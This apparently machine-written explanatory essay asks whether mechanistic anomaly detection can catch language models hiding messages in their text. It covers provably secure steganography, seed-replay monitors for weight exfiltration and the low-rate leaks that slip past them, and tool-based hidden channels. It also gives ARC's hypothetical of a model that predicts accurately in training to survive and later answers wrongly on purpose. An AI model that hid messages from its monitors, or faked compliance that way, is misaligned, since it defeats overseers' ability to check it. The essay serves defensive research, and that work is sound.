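# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to catch hidden encoding in language model text

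## What is hidden encoding, and what does mechanistic anomaly detection propose to do about it?

Steganography is hiding a message inside innocent-looking content so that an observer does not know the message exists. Encryption protects a message's contents but does not hide the fact that someone is sending one. In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem through a story about two prisoners who plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will put both prisoners in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code, so the letters must look ordinary.

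A language model can hide messages in its text, as the letter-writing prisoner does. Almost anything it writes could be worded in many acceptable ways, and the choice of wording can carry information. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, report early signs of this ability in current models. They are concerned about oversight because developers check on models partly by reading their written reasoning, and developers can't check a message they haven't noticed.

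Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposal to flag a model's output when the internal process that produced it differs from the process behind outputs people already trust. The text does not have to look odd, so MAD might catch hidden encoding even when the text shows no sign of it.

### From probabilities to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network processes the text so far through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This computation need not involve randomness, in which case the same text and the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) give the same probabilities. A sampler outside the network then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again.

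Multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. The distribution over all possible texts when the model has no message to hide is called the cover distribution, and text that carries a hidden message must imitate it. The cover distribution depends on the sampler's settings. Developers often exclude improbable tokens, for instance by keeping only the forty most probable at each step. If a hiding scheme used the forty-first, the text would have probability zero under the cover distribution, and anyone who knew the settings would have proof that it wasn't sampled normally.

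### What a reader of the text can and cannot detect

Cachin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the observer's task as a hypothesis test: a text has arrived, and the observer must decide which of two distributions it came from. Write C for the cover distribution and S for the distribution of texts that carry messages. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, measures how far apart the two are:

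KL(C‖S) = Σ C(x) · ln( C(x) / S(x) )

The sum runs over all texts x, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if this divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. He observed that at zero the adversary does no better than someone who guesses without looking at a message. The criterion assumes a strong adversary, who knows the cover distribution exactly and lacks only the secret key that sender and receiver share.

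A model can hide a message without changing the distribution its words are drawn from. Suppose it has written "The weather today is" and four next words are equally likely: mild, dull, cool and damp. The sender and receiver agree in advance to number them 00, 01, 10 and 11. They also share a key of two random bits, which they will use only once. The sender's message is 01 and the key is 11. To encrypt the message, the sender compares the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, which gives 10. The model therefore writes "cool". The receiver looks up "cool", finds 10, repeats the comparison with the key and recovers 01.

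To an observer without the key, each of the four possible keys has probability one quarter. Each key turns a given message into a different string, so each string, and therefore each word, also has probability one quarter. This is true for every message, so it holds for any mixture of messages, even if the sender wants to say the same thing every day. The cover distribution also gives each word probability one quarter, so the divergence is zero even though the word carries two bits.

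Without encryption, the sender's word choices can help a monitor detect hidden messages. Suppose the unencrypted message is 01 half the time and each of the other three possible messages a sixth of the time. "Dull" then appears in half the texts that carry a message and a quarter of those that do not. A monitor that flags every text containing "dull" catches half of the messages but also flags a quarter of the innocent texts.

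Those two fractions are the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, and Cachin's divergence limits the distance between them for any text-only monitor, meaning a detector that has what the model wrote and nothing else. However elaborate such a monitor is, its verdict comes down to a set A of texts that set off the alarm. Its true-positive rate is the probability of A under S, and its false-positive rate is the probability of A under C. The difference is the sum of S(x) − C(x) over the texts in A. To make that sum as large as possible, the monitor should put into A exactly the texts that are more probable under S than under C. The resulting maximum is the total variation distance between the distributions, equal to half the sum of |S(x) − C(x)| over all texts. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, bounds that distance in terms of the divergence:

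true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(C, S) ≤ √( KL(C‖S) / 2 )

In the unencrypted example, the divergence is about 0.131 nats, so the right-hand side is about 0.256. The total variation distance is 0.25, and flagging every "dull" already reaches it, so no other rule based on that one word could do better.

With a divergence of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.1. A monitor tuned to flag 1% of innocent texts can then catch at most 11% of the texts that carry messages. If one text in a thousand carries a message, out of 100,000 texts the monitor flags at most 11 real cases and about 999 innocent ones. The false-positive rate matters this much whenever the target is rare, including for monitors that inspect the model's internals.

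Many detectors output a score instead of a verdict, and researchers often summarise them by their AUROC. This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The limit above holds at every alarm threshold, so the AUROC can be at most ½ + δ − δ²/2, where δ is the largest possible gap. This cap is 0.595 when δ = 0.1 and exactly 0.5 for a perfectly secure scheme.

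The divergence in these formulas is measured over all the text the monitor reads, so it grows with the length of the text unless the scheme leaks exactly zero. A scheme that leaks 0.0001 nats per token reaches 0.02 nats after 200 tokens and 2 nats after 20,000. At 2 nats, the right-hand side equals 1 and the bound no longer protects the sender.

For a long time perfect security seemed to have little practical use, because the known schemes worked only for special cover distributions, such as the uniform one in the weather example, and real next-word probabilities are uneven. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) removed this restriction in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. A coupling is a joint distribution over two variables that keeps each one's distribution unchanged. They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it links the encrypted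 bits to the texts through a coupling, and that the couplings with the lowest joint entropy carry the most information. They ran a practical version on GPT-2, an early language model, and measured a divergence on the order of the computer's rounding error, many orders of magnitude smaller than those of three earlier methods.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) had set a weaker requirement, computational security, under which the two distributions may differ but no efficient test can tell them apart. The 2009 journal version, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford under the same title, defines this as a game against Simmons's warden. The warden knows the cover distribution and the hiding algorithm, and he picks the messages. He must then decide whether the texts he is shown carry those messages or are ordinary. His "advantage" is the probability that he raises the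 alarm on texts with hidden messages minus the probability that he raises it on ordinary texts, which is again a true-positive rate minus a false-positive rate. A scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden with a realistic amount of computing time.

The weaker notion has the practical advantage that a computationally secure scheme can use a short key for a long correspondence, whereas the example above used up two key bits for two message bits. Hopper and his co-authors showed that such schemes exist for any sufficiently varied channel if and only if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, which most cryptographers believe in) and the sender can draw samples from the cover distribution. Language models are built to draw samples from a distribution over texts. A warden with unlimited time could still break such a scheme by trying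 every key, so the guarantee is strictly weaker than Cachin's, but the difference is slight for anyone who has to run a monitor on real hardware.

These theorems cover only schemes that meet the definitions, so a model that hides its message clumsily may leave traces that a careful reader can find. But the reader of a language model's output is worse off than Simmons's warden because the reader is not given the cover distribution. Anwar and colleagues point out that building one for a model's written reasoning is circular, because collecting benign examples requires already knowing which examples are benign. They add that what counts as ordinary reasoning varies a good deal from model to model. In practice, people instead ask another model whether a text seems suspicious or illegible. This works only if hidden content looks strange, but it may look entirely normal, and strange text can be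 a harmless by-product of training.

### Asking why the model wrote it

The limit on text-only monitors depends on the assumption that the verdict is based on the text alone, so it does not apply to a monitor with other information. Anwar and colleagues look at what the text does for its readers. If a recipient who may know the code gains more from a text than an equally capable reader who does not know it, the text probably contains something extra. A white-box monitor instead looks inside the model that wrote the text. It can read the activations, output probabilities or weights, and mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is one proposal for how to use them.

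The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out when people cannot check the answer. Their example involves a diamond in a vault rather than hidden messages. Cameras film the diamond, and a machine-learning system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there. A prediction that the cameras will show a diamond does not guarantee that it will be, because a thief who tampers with the cameras can produce the same pictures.

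Christiano suggested comparing the reasons for a model's predictions. His method starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and looks for the explanation, in terms of the model's own workings, of why it predicts a steady picture in those cases. Perhaps the model represents light bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that does not change between frames. The next step is to test whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction in a new case. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays steady for a different reason, namely that he studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even a replica exact to the atom would not restore the normal reason, because the atoms ordinarily stay put when small disturbances cannot shift them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave their pattern as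 it was. Christiano also suggested that a theft which kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason might be impossible, and that an action which did so could plausibly count as not stealing it.

The general problem does not require the vault. It involves a model, a property of its output, and a trusted set of examples on which people assume the model works normally. When the output on a new input has that property, MAD estimates how much of the behaviour the normal reasons account for and flags the input if they account for too little. ARC wanted to make "reason" precise with heuristic arguments, which are formal but unproved explanations. The basic definition does not depend on that choice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses essentially the same definition and tests it by slightly changing the model's weights and recording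 whether its behaviour on the new input changes together with its behaviour on the trusted set.

Their illustration is closer to present practice than the diamond. An image classifier has a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker has planted and a particular trigger sets off. It may give the same label, "airplane", because the picture has the features of an airplane or because somebody has put a small checkerboard pattern in it. Most experimental work on MAD uses backdoors because researchers can create them on demand, whereas they have no reliable supply of models that deceive people of their own accord.

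"Unusual" can therefore refer to the output, the activations or the mechanism, and one can be unusual while another is normal. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Xu began with the example of a factory that inspects widgets. The inspectors do not know what every bad widget looks like, but most widgets are good, so they measure each one and reject those far from the average. A text-only monitor applies this kind of inspection to outputs. One can do the same with activations by, for example, fitting a bell curve to those that trusted inputs produce and flagging a new input whose activations lie far outside it.

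Activations are evidence about a model's mechanism, but they are not the mechanism itself. Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add and is then given larger numbers than any it saw in training. Its activations may well be unfamiliar, but if it still adds by the same method, a mechanistic detector should not flag it. Conversely, Keenan and colleagues cite work in which attackers triggered harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to their normal pattern.

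In the weather example, the output doesn't reveal a message, since each word appears a quarter of the time with or without one. The mechanism does differ, at least if one counts the whole system that produced the word. An ordinary text contains "cool" because of a random draw, while a text with a message contains it because the encrypted string was 10. Whether the activations also differ depends on where the encoding computation, the processing that turns the secret into a choice of words, takes place.

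A more familiar white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. To train one to detect hidden messages, they would need activations from texts correctly labelled as containing a message or not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a probe can find only the concepts its makers were already looking for. It adds that probes pick up correlations, and may detect a property from activations that play no part in producing the output. A probe for one encoding scheme may therefore work very well on that scheme and fail on another. MAD needs only examples of normal operation, which is an advantage when the adversary chooses the code. However, an alarm does not identify what is wrong, or establish that anything is wrong.

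Full reverse engineering would identify the mechanism behind a hidden encoding. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. Keenan and colleagues regard that as intractable for large models. MAD only has to detect that an unfamiliar mechanism is active, and people can investigate afterwards. But it has to be right about individual outputs, and there is some reason to worry that existing methods won't be. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the partial wiring diagrams researchers extract from networks can match a model's average performance on a task while poorly describing how it handles any one example.

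The other standing difficulty is that a new mechanism may be harmless. Xu told Filan that this is manageable when new inputs come from the same source as the trusted set. If the trusted set has a million examples, a mechanism that none of them used is unlikely to occur more than about once in a million further inputs, so a detector could flag every new mechanism and still raise few false alarms. This reasoning no longer holds when the inputs change over time. If a model's trusted examples all date from before 2023, a detector may flag the year 2024 itself as an anomaly. The same problem arises in the diamond example in ARC's paper. If nobody attempts a robbery in the trusted set, a clever, honest defence against a robber may look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras.

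A message hidden in well-made text is hard to detect for any monitor that reads only the text, and with the best schemes it is provably impossible. But the mechanism that produces such text still differs from ordinary sampling. The question is whether a detector based only on how a model normally produces text can recognise when the model is hiding a message in it. Most of the direct evidence about what this difference looks like inside a model comes from probes and from encodings without a security proof, so it bears only indirectly on the schemes that text-only monitors provably cannot detect.

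## Where must the encoding take place for a monitor of the model's internals to see it?

A monitor of activations can observe only what happens inside the network. In the weather example, the network could turn the encrypted string 10 into the word "cool", using either a secret in its prompt or behaviour that training put into its weights. The sampler could also do it after the network has run, or an external program could, if the model can call one.

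### The sampler

The scheme that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran on GPT-2 encodes the message at the sampler, and so do newer ones. The network computes its probabilities as usual, and a program outside it replaces the random draw with a choice that depends on the encrypted message. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) includes a 25-word GPT-2 continuation that carries 128 secret bits next to a normally sampled one of the same length, and both ramble, as GPT-2's text tends to.

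If texts with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as cover texts, reading GPT-2's activations would not help anyone tell them apart. The argument for this does not come from a published source. With the prompt and weights fixed, the activations at each position are a function of the tokens so far, so we can write f(x) for all the activations for a text x. The sampler affects them only through the token it picks, which becomes part of the input at the next step. Since x has the same distribution with or without a message, so does the pair (x, f(x)). A monitor of text and activations has only this pair, so any alarm rule it uses goes off equally often in both cases and has an AUROC of 0.5.

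In the example, the network assigns a probability of one quarter to each of "mild", "dull", "cool" and "damp", whichever word the program is about to pick. After the program picks "cool", the network's activations are the same ones that always follow "cool".

The same reasoning covers slightly imperfect schemes. An alarm rule on activations picks out the set of texts x for which f(x) triggers the alarm. The limit on text-only monitors applies to every set of texts, so it applies to this one. Rounding errors on real hardware mean that activations are not exactly a function of the tokens, but this makes no difference as long as the errors do not depend on the message.

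A similar argument works for computational security. Suppose an efficient detector of activations had an advantage of 0.1. A warden with the model's weights could run the network over any text, which takes no more computation than generating it did, and apply the detector to the resulting activations. The warden would then get the same advantage from the text alone. A scheme that is secure against every efficient warden with the weights is therefore secure against every efficient activation monitor. Activations can still be useful against schemes without a security proof, because a difference that is hard to find in the words may be easy for a simple classifier to find in the activations.

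*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about some methods that use activations to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. These methods replay the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and compare activations. A match shows that the text is consistent with a forward pass (one run of the network over its input), but not that the model's sampling procedure chose the words. A dishonest provider could write any text and compute the matching activations afterwards.

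### Replaying the sampler with its seed

A monitor can get around this result if it can compute which token the sampler should have chosen. Computers usually generate the randomness for sampling from a short number called a seed. One common method uses the seed to generate a random offset for each token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the prompt, the weights and the seed can repeat the calculation and find the one token the sampler should have chosen.

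Suppose the seed prescribes "dull" in the weather example, but the server returns "cool" because the encrypted string is 10. "Cool" is just as ordinary a word, but it does not match the seed. If the encrypted string is independent of the seed, the returned word matches the prescribed one a quarter of the time, and ten such words would all match about once in a million attempts. The text alone has the cover distribution, but the text and seed together do not have the distribution that honest sampling gives them.

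Rinberg and colleagues designed a system of this kind to stop a compromised server from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. The provider logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate trusted server then replays a random sample that the attacker must not be able to predict. Because each answer already exists, the trusted server can process all the answer's tokens in parallel, which is several times faster than generating them was.

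Even without tampering, replays do not match the original output exactly. Computers round off when they add numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal totals, this small change can swap their order. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each returned token is under the recorded seed, given this noise. They treat a token as safe if it is plausible, suspicious if it is implausible but among the model's top few choices, and dangerous if it is implausible and outside those top few. An attacker who chooses only from n acceptable tokens can send at most log₂ n bits per token.

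They tested this on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculate that an undetected attacker would keep less than 0.5% of the channel's original capacity, so a one-day theft would take more than 200 days. This capacity estimate is an upper bound based on the tokens the verifier would accept, and they expect real attacks to achieve less. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while the introduction gives 0.01%.

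Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the same idea against actual encodings. On four open models, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens failed to match in honest replays, so 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one mismatch. Counting responses with mismatches is therefore nearly useless. They instead measured how far ahead the prescribed token was, since rounding errors rarely overturn a large lead.

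Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. The score grows when responses have more wide-margin mismatches than honest traffic has, and shrinks when they don't. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. If the server is honest, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for calibration errors brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. This guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration.

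An attacker who does not know the seed has to deviate from it wherever the message requires. At rates of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the monitor caught such attacks after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can deviate only at near-ties, where honest servers produce mismatches too. Detection of these attacks varied widely. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 responses, while on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught one of 0.030. These detection rates are less certain than they appear because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built their 1,000 test streams by resampling a limited set of responses.

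They also tried the classifier of Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. It missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed and raised an alarm on every honest stream used for comparison in that test. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to turn the token labels into an alarm, so this result is evidence against one way of using their classifier, not against their limit on capacity.

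A leak of 0.03 bits per token is far too slow to steal a large model, but it would deliver a 128-bit password in about 4,300 tokens. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that even a single bit can do serious harm if sender and receiver both understand which question it answers, such as whether somebody is likely to default on a loan.

Replay also depends on where the seed comes from. If attackers can choose the seed, they can keep trying new ones until an honest sample happens to carry the right bits, and that sample will pass every check. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries, however. Finally, a replay runs the same network on the same prompt, so if the network did the encoding, the replay will reproduce the encoded text and the text will pass. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their system offers no defence in one such case,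 where a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

### An external tool

When an external program turns the secret into text, that computation doesn't appear in the model's activations. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents with realistic access to tools can build hidden channels that are undetectable to a monitor that sees their messages but not their tool use.

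The network still takes part, because it has to call the program and may have to copy out the result. The call leaves a record that a monitor could read. The activations may give an earlier sign. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any output appears, the activations differ depending on whether the model will encode something itself or hand the job to a tool. Copying gives another sign, because a model that copies a passage is almost certain of each next word, which makes its output probabilities unusually concentrated. The same happens when a model quotes a document or pastes in the result of a calculation, so neither sign shows that the copied text contains a message.

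### The network itself

Now suppose that the network does the encoding and the sampler is honest, which a replay can help to establish. The sampler's randomness is then independent of the message, so the message can affect the text only through the probabilities that the network outputs. Those probabilities must therefore change with the message by at least some minimum amount. The argument below, like the one about the sampler, is a deduction from standard information theory and does not come from a published source.

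The entropy of a distribution, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how uncertain the outcome is. Four equally likely words have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Write M for the message, K for the key and X for the text, and suppose that a receiver with the key learns R bits about the message from the text on average. Then:

H(X | M, K) = H(X | K) − R ≤ H(X) − R = H(C) − R

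The first step holds because mutual information is symmetric: if the text removes R bits of uncertainty about the message, the message removes R bits about the text. The inequality holds because knowing the key cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the text. The last step assumes perfect security, which means the texts have the cover distribution C.

Once the message, the key and the rest of the prompt are fixed, only the sampler's draws are uncertain. The left-hand side is therefore the entropy of the network's next-token probabilities, summed over the text and averaged over runs. This entropy must be at least R bits per text below the cover entropy, and a white-box monitor can read the probabilities that determine it.

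In the weather example, a network with the message 01 and the key 11 has to put all its probability on "cool". The entropy in that run is 0, which is the original 2 bits minus the 2 bits sent. With another key, the network would put all its probability on another word, so the four words remain equally likely on average over the keys, even though no single run resembles ordinary writing. If the network sent only one bit, it could split its probability between two of the words and keep 1 bit of entropy.

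The bound also holds for computationally secure schemes, apart from a negligible error. A text's surprise under the cover distribution, −log₂ C(x), is easy to compute with the model, so its average must be almost the same for texts with and without messages. Otherwise a warden could use it to tell them apart. The argument needs only an upper limit on the entropy of the texts with messages, and their average surprise is such a limit.

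Entropy cannot be negative, so R is at most H(C). Rinberg and colleagues prove a version of this limit directly, and *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) uses the entropy per token as the theoretical maximum for its scheme's capacity.

#### What the monitor has to compare against

Low entropy is not suspicious by itself. After "The United States of", almost any model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word. To recognise a drop in entropy, the monitor needs to compare the model's entropy with what it would have been at the same point if the model had no message to send.

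If the secret is in the prompt, the monitor can run the network over the same text with the suspect part of the prompt removed, but it must also keep the probabilities or activations from the original run to compare. Like the activation monitor in the sampler case, a monitor that has only the visible text and replays it without the secret gets no information beyond what is already in the text.

If training put the encoding into the weights, removing part of the prompt may not help, and the natural comparison is with a copy of the model from before that training. Researchers have built such models on purpose. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) fine-tunes models (trains them further on a narrow task) to encode a secret in their output. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) uses random 32-bit secrets and 32-token texts, which works out to one bit per token.

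A monitor with a reference can compare whole sets of probabilities, not only their entropies. The KL divergence of the network's actual probabilities from the reference probabilities, summed over the text, is at least R bits on average, whether or not the scheme is secure. This average equals the information that the text carries about the message and key together, which is at least R, plus the divergence of message-bearing texts from the cover distribution, which cannot be negative. A model that reliably transmits 32 random bits must therefore differ from its reference by at least 32 bits per text on average.

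An observer can also notice a drop without looking inside the model. In the weather example, a network that always receives the same secret and key will write "cool" every time, so anyone who can run the exact prompt repeatedly, secret included, will see that the other three words never appear. Perfect hiding in ordinary use therefore requires the key, or something that serves the same purpose, to change from one text to the next.

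Both kinds of reference have a weakness. Removing an innocent instruction from a prompt also changes the model's probabilities, and a copy from before training differs in everything else the training taught. A model that has worked out an answer before writing it down will be less uncertain about its words than one that has not, even when there is no hidden message. The monitor would have to learn from innocent examples how large these drops in uncertainty normally are, which for written reasoning leads to the circularity that Anwar and colleagues pointed out.

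#### When the drop is too small to notice

The bound grows with the rate of the message, so slow messages leave faint traces. Suppose a model's next-token entropy averages 2 bits and varies between positions with a standard deviation of 2 bits. A monitor that has only these overall figures can detect a message of 1 bit per token within a few dozen tokens. For a message of 0.02 bits per token, if positions are treated as independent, it takes 10,000 tokens for the random error in the average to shrink to 0.02 bits, and a reliable alarm would need several times more. A separate reference for each position would remove much of this variation, provided it was accurate to within a few hundredths of a bit.

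The trace is also fainter in predictable text. If the cover distribution has only 0.1 bits of entropy per token, as it might in routine computer code, a secure scheme can send at most 0.1 bits per token and can lower the entropy by no more than that. Even this low rate may be enough for the sender, given the single-bit argument.

### What current models can encode unaided

Much of the evidence about encoding inside the network comes from telling models to do it and checking the results. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested 34 models on a counting task. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while making the first letters of its sentences spell out a sequence of digits in a letter code. Where possible, Karpov turned off the separate reasoning that some models do before they answer.

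Most models did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, encoded complete four-digit sequences correctly in 54% of attempts, and no model managed a complete sequence of 16 or more. When every number was a single digit, Opus 4.5 got all of its eight-digit sequences right. Those sequences were simple, because the numbers had to be evenly spaced, which leaves little to do with eight single digits except count in ones. The model still had to fit eight sentences to the required letters, though, and a second model monitoring the texts did not detect the encoding.

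Using hidden text to reason is much harder. Karpov gave five models problems that they could usually solve by writing out their working but not by answering directly, and asked them to hide the working in an answer to a different question. He counted a success only if the answer was right, the monitor did not detect the hidden working, and the model failed the same problem when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops. No model succeeded more than 11% of the time on any type of problem, and most success rates were zero. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops but not covertly, and no problems covertly but not with the full stops.

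Tests of this kind can underestimate what a model has encoded if they rely on a second model to read the message. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, collected 7,200 texts from three smaller models under six encoding rules and used a program to check whether each message was present. The program found the message in 168 texts from which the decoding model had failed to recover it. In 706 texts, the program could reconstruct the message from patterns the instructions had not spelled out, in word lengths or the first letters of words. For example, an odd or even number of letters in a word might stand for a 1 or a 0. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 675 of the 706 texts.

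Tailor and colleagues added some of their checks after looking at the texts, so they call those findings exploratory. But when they ran the added checks on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, they found no matches, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. This matters for anyone building a monitor, because it means a model may follow an instruction to encode without using the code the researchers had in mind.

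Neither Karpov nor Tailor and colleagues tested a provably secure scheme, so their results don't show whether a model can run one within its own forward passes. The model would have to combine the message with a key and adjust its output probabilities by the right amounts, within the fixed number of layers available for each token. The acrostics in Karpov's test are much cruder. They force a particular letter at the start of a sentence even when it is unlikely there, so they should cause a sharp drop in entropy at those positions and may distort the text enough for a careful reader to notice.

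## How would heuristic arguments identify an abnormal mechanism, and how far has that work got?

Many innocent things make a model's next word more predictable, so a monitor that finds the model almost certain to write "cool" still has to find out why. ARC proposes testing whether the reasons that normally explain the model's outputs also explain this one.

### Checking a new output against the normal reasons

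ARC describes the problem with a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output. ARC's own examples do not involve hidden messages, but the method also applies to them. For example, f(x) could be the probability that the model gives to its most likely next word after the text x. Suppose f averages 0.6 over the trusted set and is 0.99 on a new text. The detector has to estimate how much of the 0.39 difference comes from the reasons that normally make f rise and fall. If an earlier sentence mentioned a cold front, the model's usual way of using context may account for all of it. If the prompt contained the encrypted string 10 and the model looked up the matching word, the usual reasons account for very little.

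The method compares what makes f vary, not which parts of the network are active. ARC imagines a model that predicts videos but really wants to produce paperclips. In training it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. Later it gives wrong answers on purpose to help a robot rebellion. It uses the same knowledge of the world both times, but in training its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos do, and later they vary with whatever serves its plan. ARC hopes that an explanation of the first pattern would not cover the second. A model that hides a message would presumably also use its ordinary grammar and vocabulary, so a detector that only checked for unfamiliar parts of the network might miss it.

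A model behaves as it does for many reasons, and the people running the detector do not know which of them are bad. ARC's method requires only that bad reasons cause at most a small share, ε, of the behaviour on the trusted set. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour there. Given a new input, the detector searches for the plausibly good set that accounts for the least of the model's behaviour on it. If that set leaves the behaviour unexplained, the detector treats the input as abnormal.

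Suppose that when a model is nearly certain of its next word in trusted texts, the reason is a fixed phrase in 60% of cases, copying from earlier text in 30%, grammar in 9.95% and an unidentified reason in 0.05%. If ε is 0.1%, a plausibly good set of reasons must cover at least 99.9% of cases. It must include grammar, because the other reasons cover only 90.05%, but it can leave out the unidentified reason and still cover 99.95%. The detector therefore passes a new input on which grammar makes the model certain and flags one on which only the unidentified reason does. It would flag that input even if the reason were a hidden code that had slipped into a few of the trusted texts.

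The method fails if normal behaviour has too many small reasons. With 10,000 equally common reasons, each covers 0.01% of cases, so a plausibly good set can leave out any ten of them. Some plausibly good set will then omit the reason for any new output, so the detector flags everything. A cleaner trusted set would help because it allows a smaller ε. The reasons must also behave like terms in a sum that the detector can keep or drop. If it could define "reasons" as freely as a classifier draws boundaries, it could always exclude the one new case and treat it as unexplained.

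ARC also sketched a way to avoid false alarms over a genuine but unfamiliar defence against a robber. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. After a successful defence, both sensors read normally because the diamond is still there. A thief has to fool each sensor. ARC would require the chosen reasons to explain each reading separately on the new input, and then test whether they also explain why the two readings agree. After a successful defence they do, because the diamond's presence still causes the agreement. ARC postponed this idea until it knew what an explanation would look like mathematically.

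### Estimates that an argument can overturn

A mathematical proof would be the most reliable explanation, but it is impractical for a large network. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work in which researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on an algorithmic task, then proved lower limits on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gave the best limit but required the longest proof. Shorter proofs gave weaker limits because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between parts of the network, even interactions that don't affect the result.

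Heuristic arguments start from the opposite assumption, that parts are unrelated until somebody points out a relation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. Near one million, about 7.2% of whole numbers are prime. Nobody can easily calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, so the default is to multiply:

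0.072 × 0.072 ≈ 0.0052, or 5.2 pairs per thousand numbers

The first estimate doesn't account for the fact that if x is prime it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too. Odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general, which raises the estimate to about 10.5. Divisibility by three then lowers it. A random number has a two-thirds chance of not being divisible by three, but if x is a large prime, the chance for x + 2 is only one half. This multiplies the estimate by ¾, giving about 7.9. All the corrections that mathematicians know of together bring it to about 6.9, roughly 30% above the first estimate.

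A single argument can also overturn an estimate. For pairs of primes x and x + 1, the default is again 5.2 per thousand, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so no such pairs exist with x above 2. Christiano and his co-authors stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only bad luck, not the chance that somebody will later notice such a relation.

To make this precise, they define a heuristic estimator, which takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. It does not have to find the arguments itself, just as a proof checker is given a statement and a supposed proof and only decides whether the proof is valid.

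A neural network is a long calculation, so the estimator has to carry its guesses through many steps. The same paper shows what can go wrong with a tiny logic circuit that has three random input bits. Its last gate gives 1 when exactly one of two earlier values is 1. Treating every step as independent gives each of those values a probability of ⅜ of being 1, and gives the circuit as a whole:

(⅜ × ⅝) + (⅝ × ⅜) = 30/64 ≈ 0.47

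The true figure is 0.25. The two values tend to agree because they depend on a shared input, so "exactly one" is less common than estimated. Given an argument that includes the shared input, the estimator could correct its estimate.

Christiano and his co-authors list six properties that a sensible estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, its estimates should be consistent with any proof it receives, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often estimates probabilities to be below 0 or above 1.

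They also warn that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1 and the original estimate was closer. Someone looking for such misleading arguments will usually find some. Anyone building a monitor on heuristic arguments would therefore have to consider who chooses the arguments, especially if the model under suspicion could influence them.

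### How to tell a good explanation from a poor one

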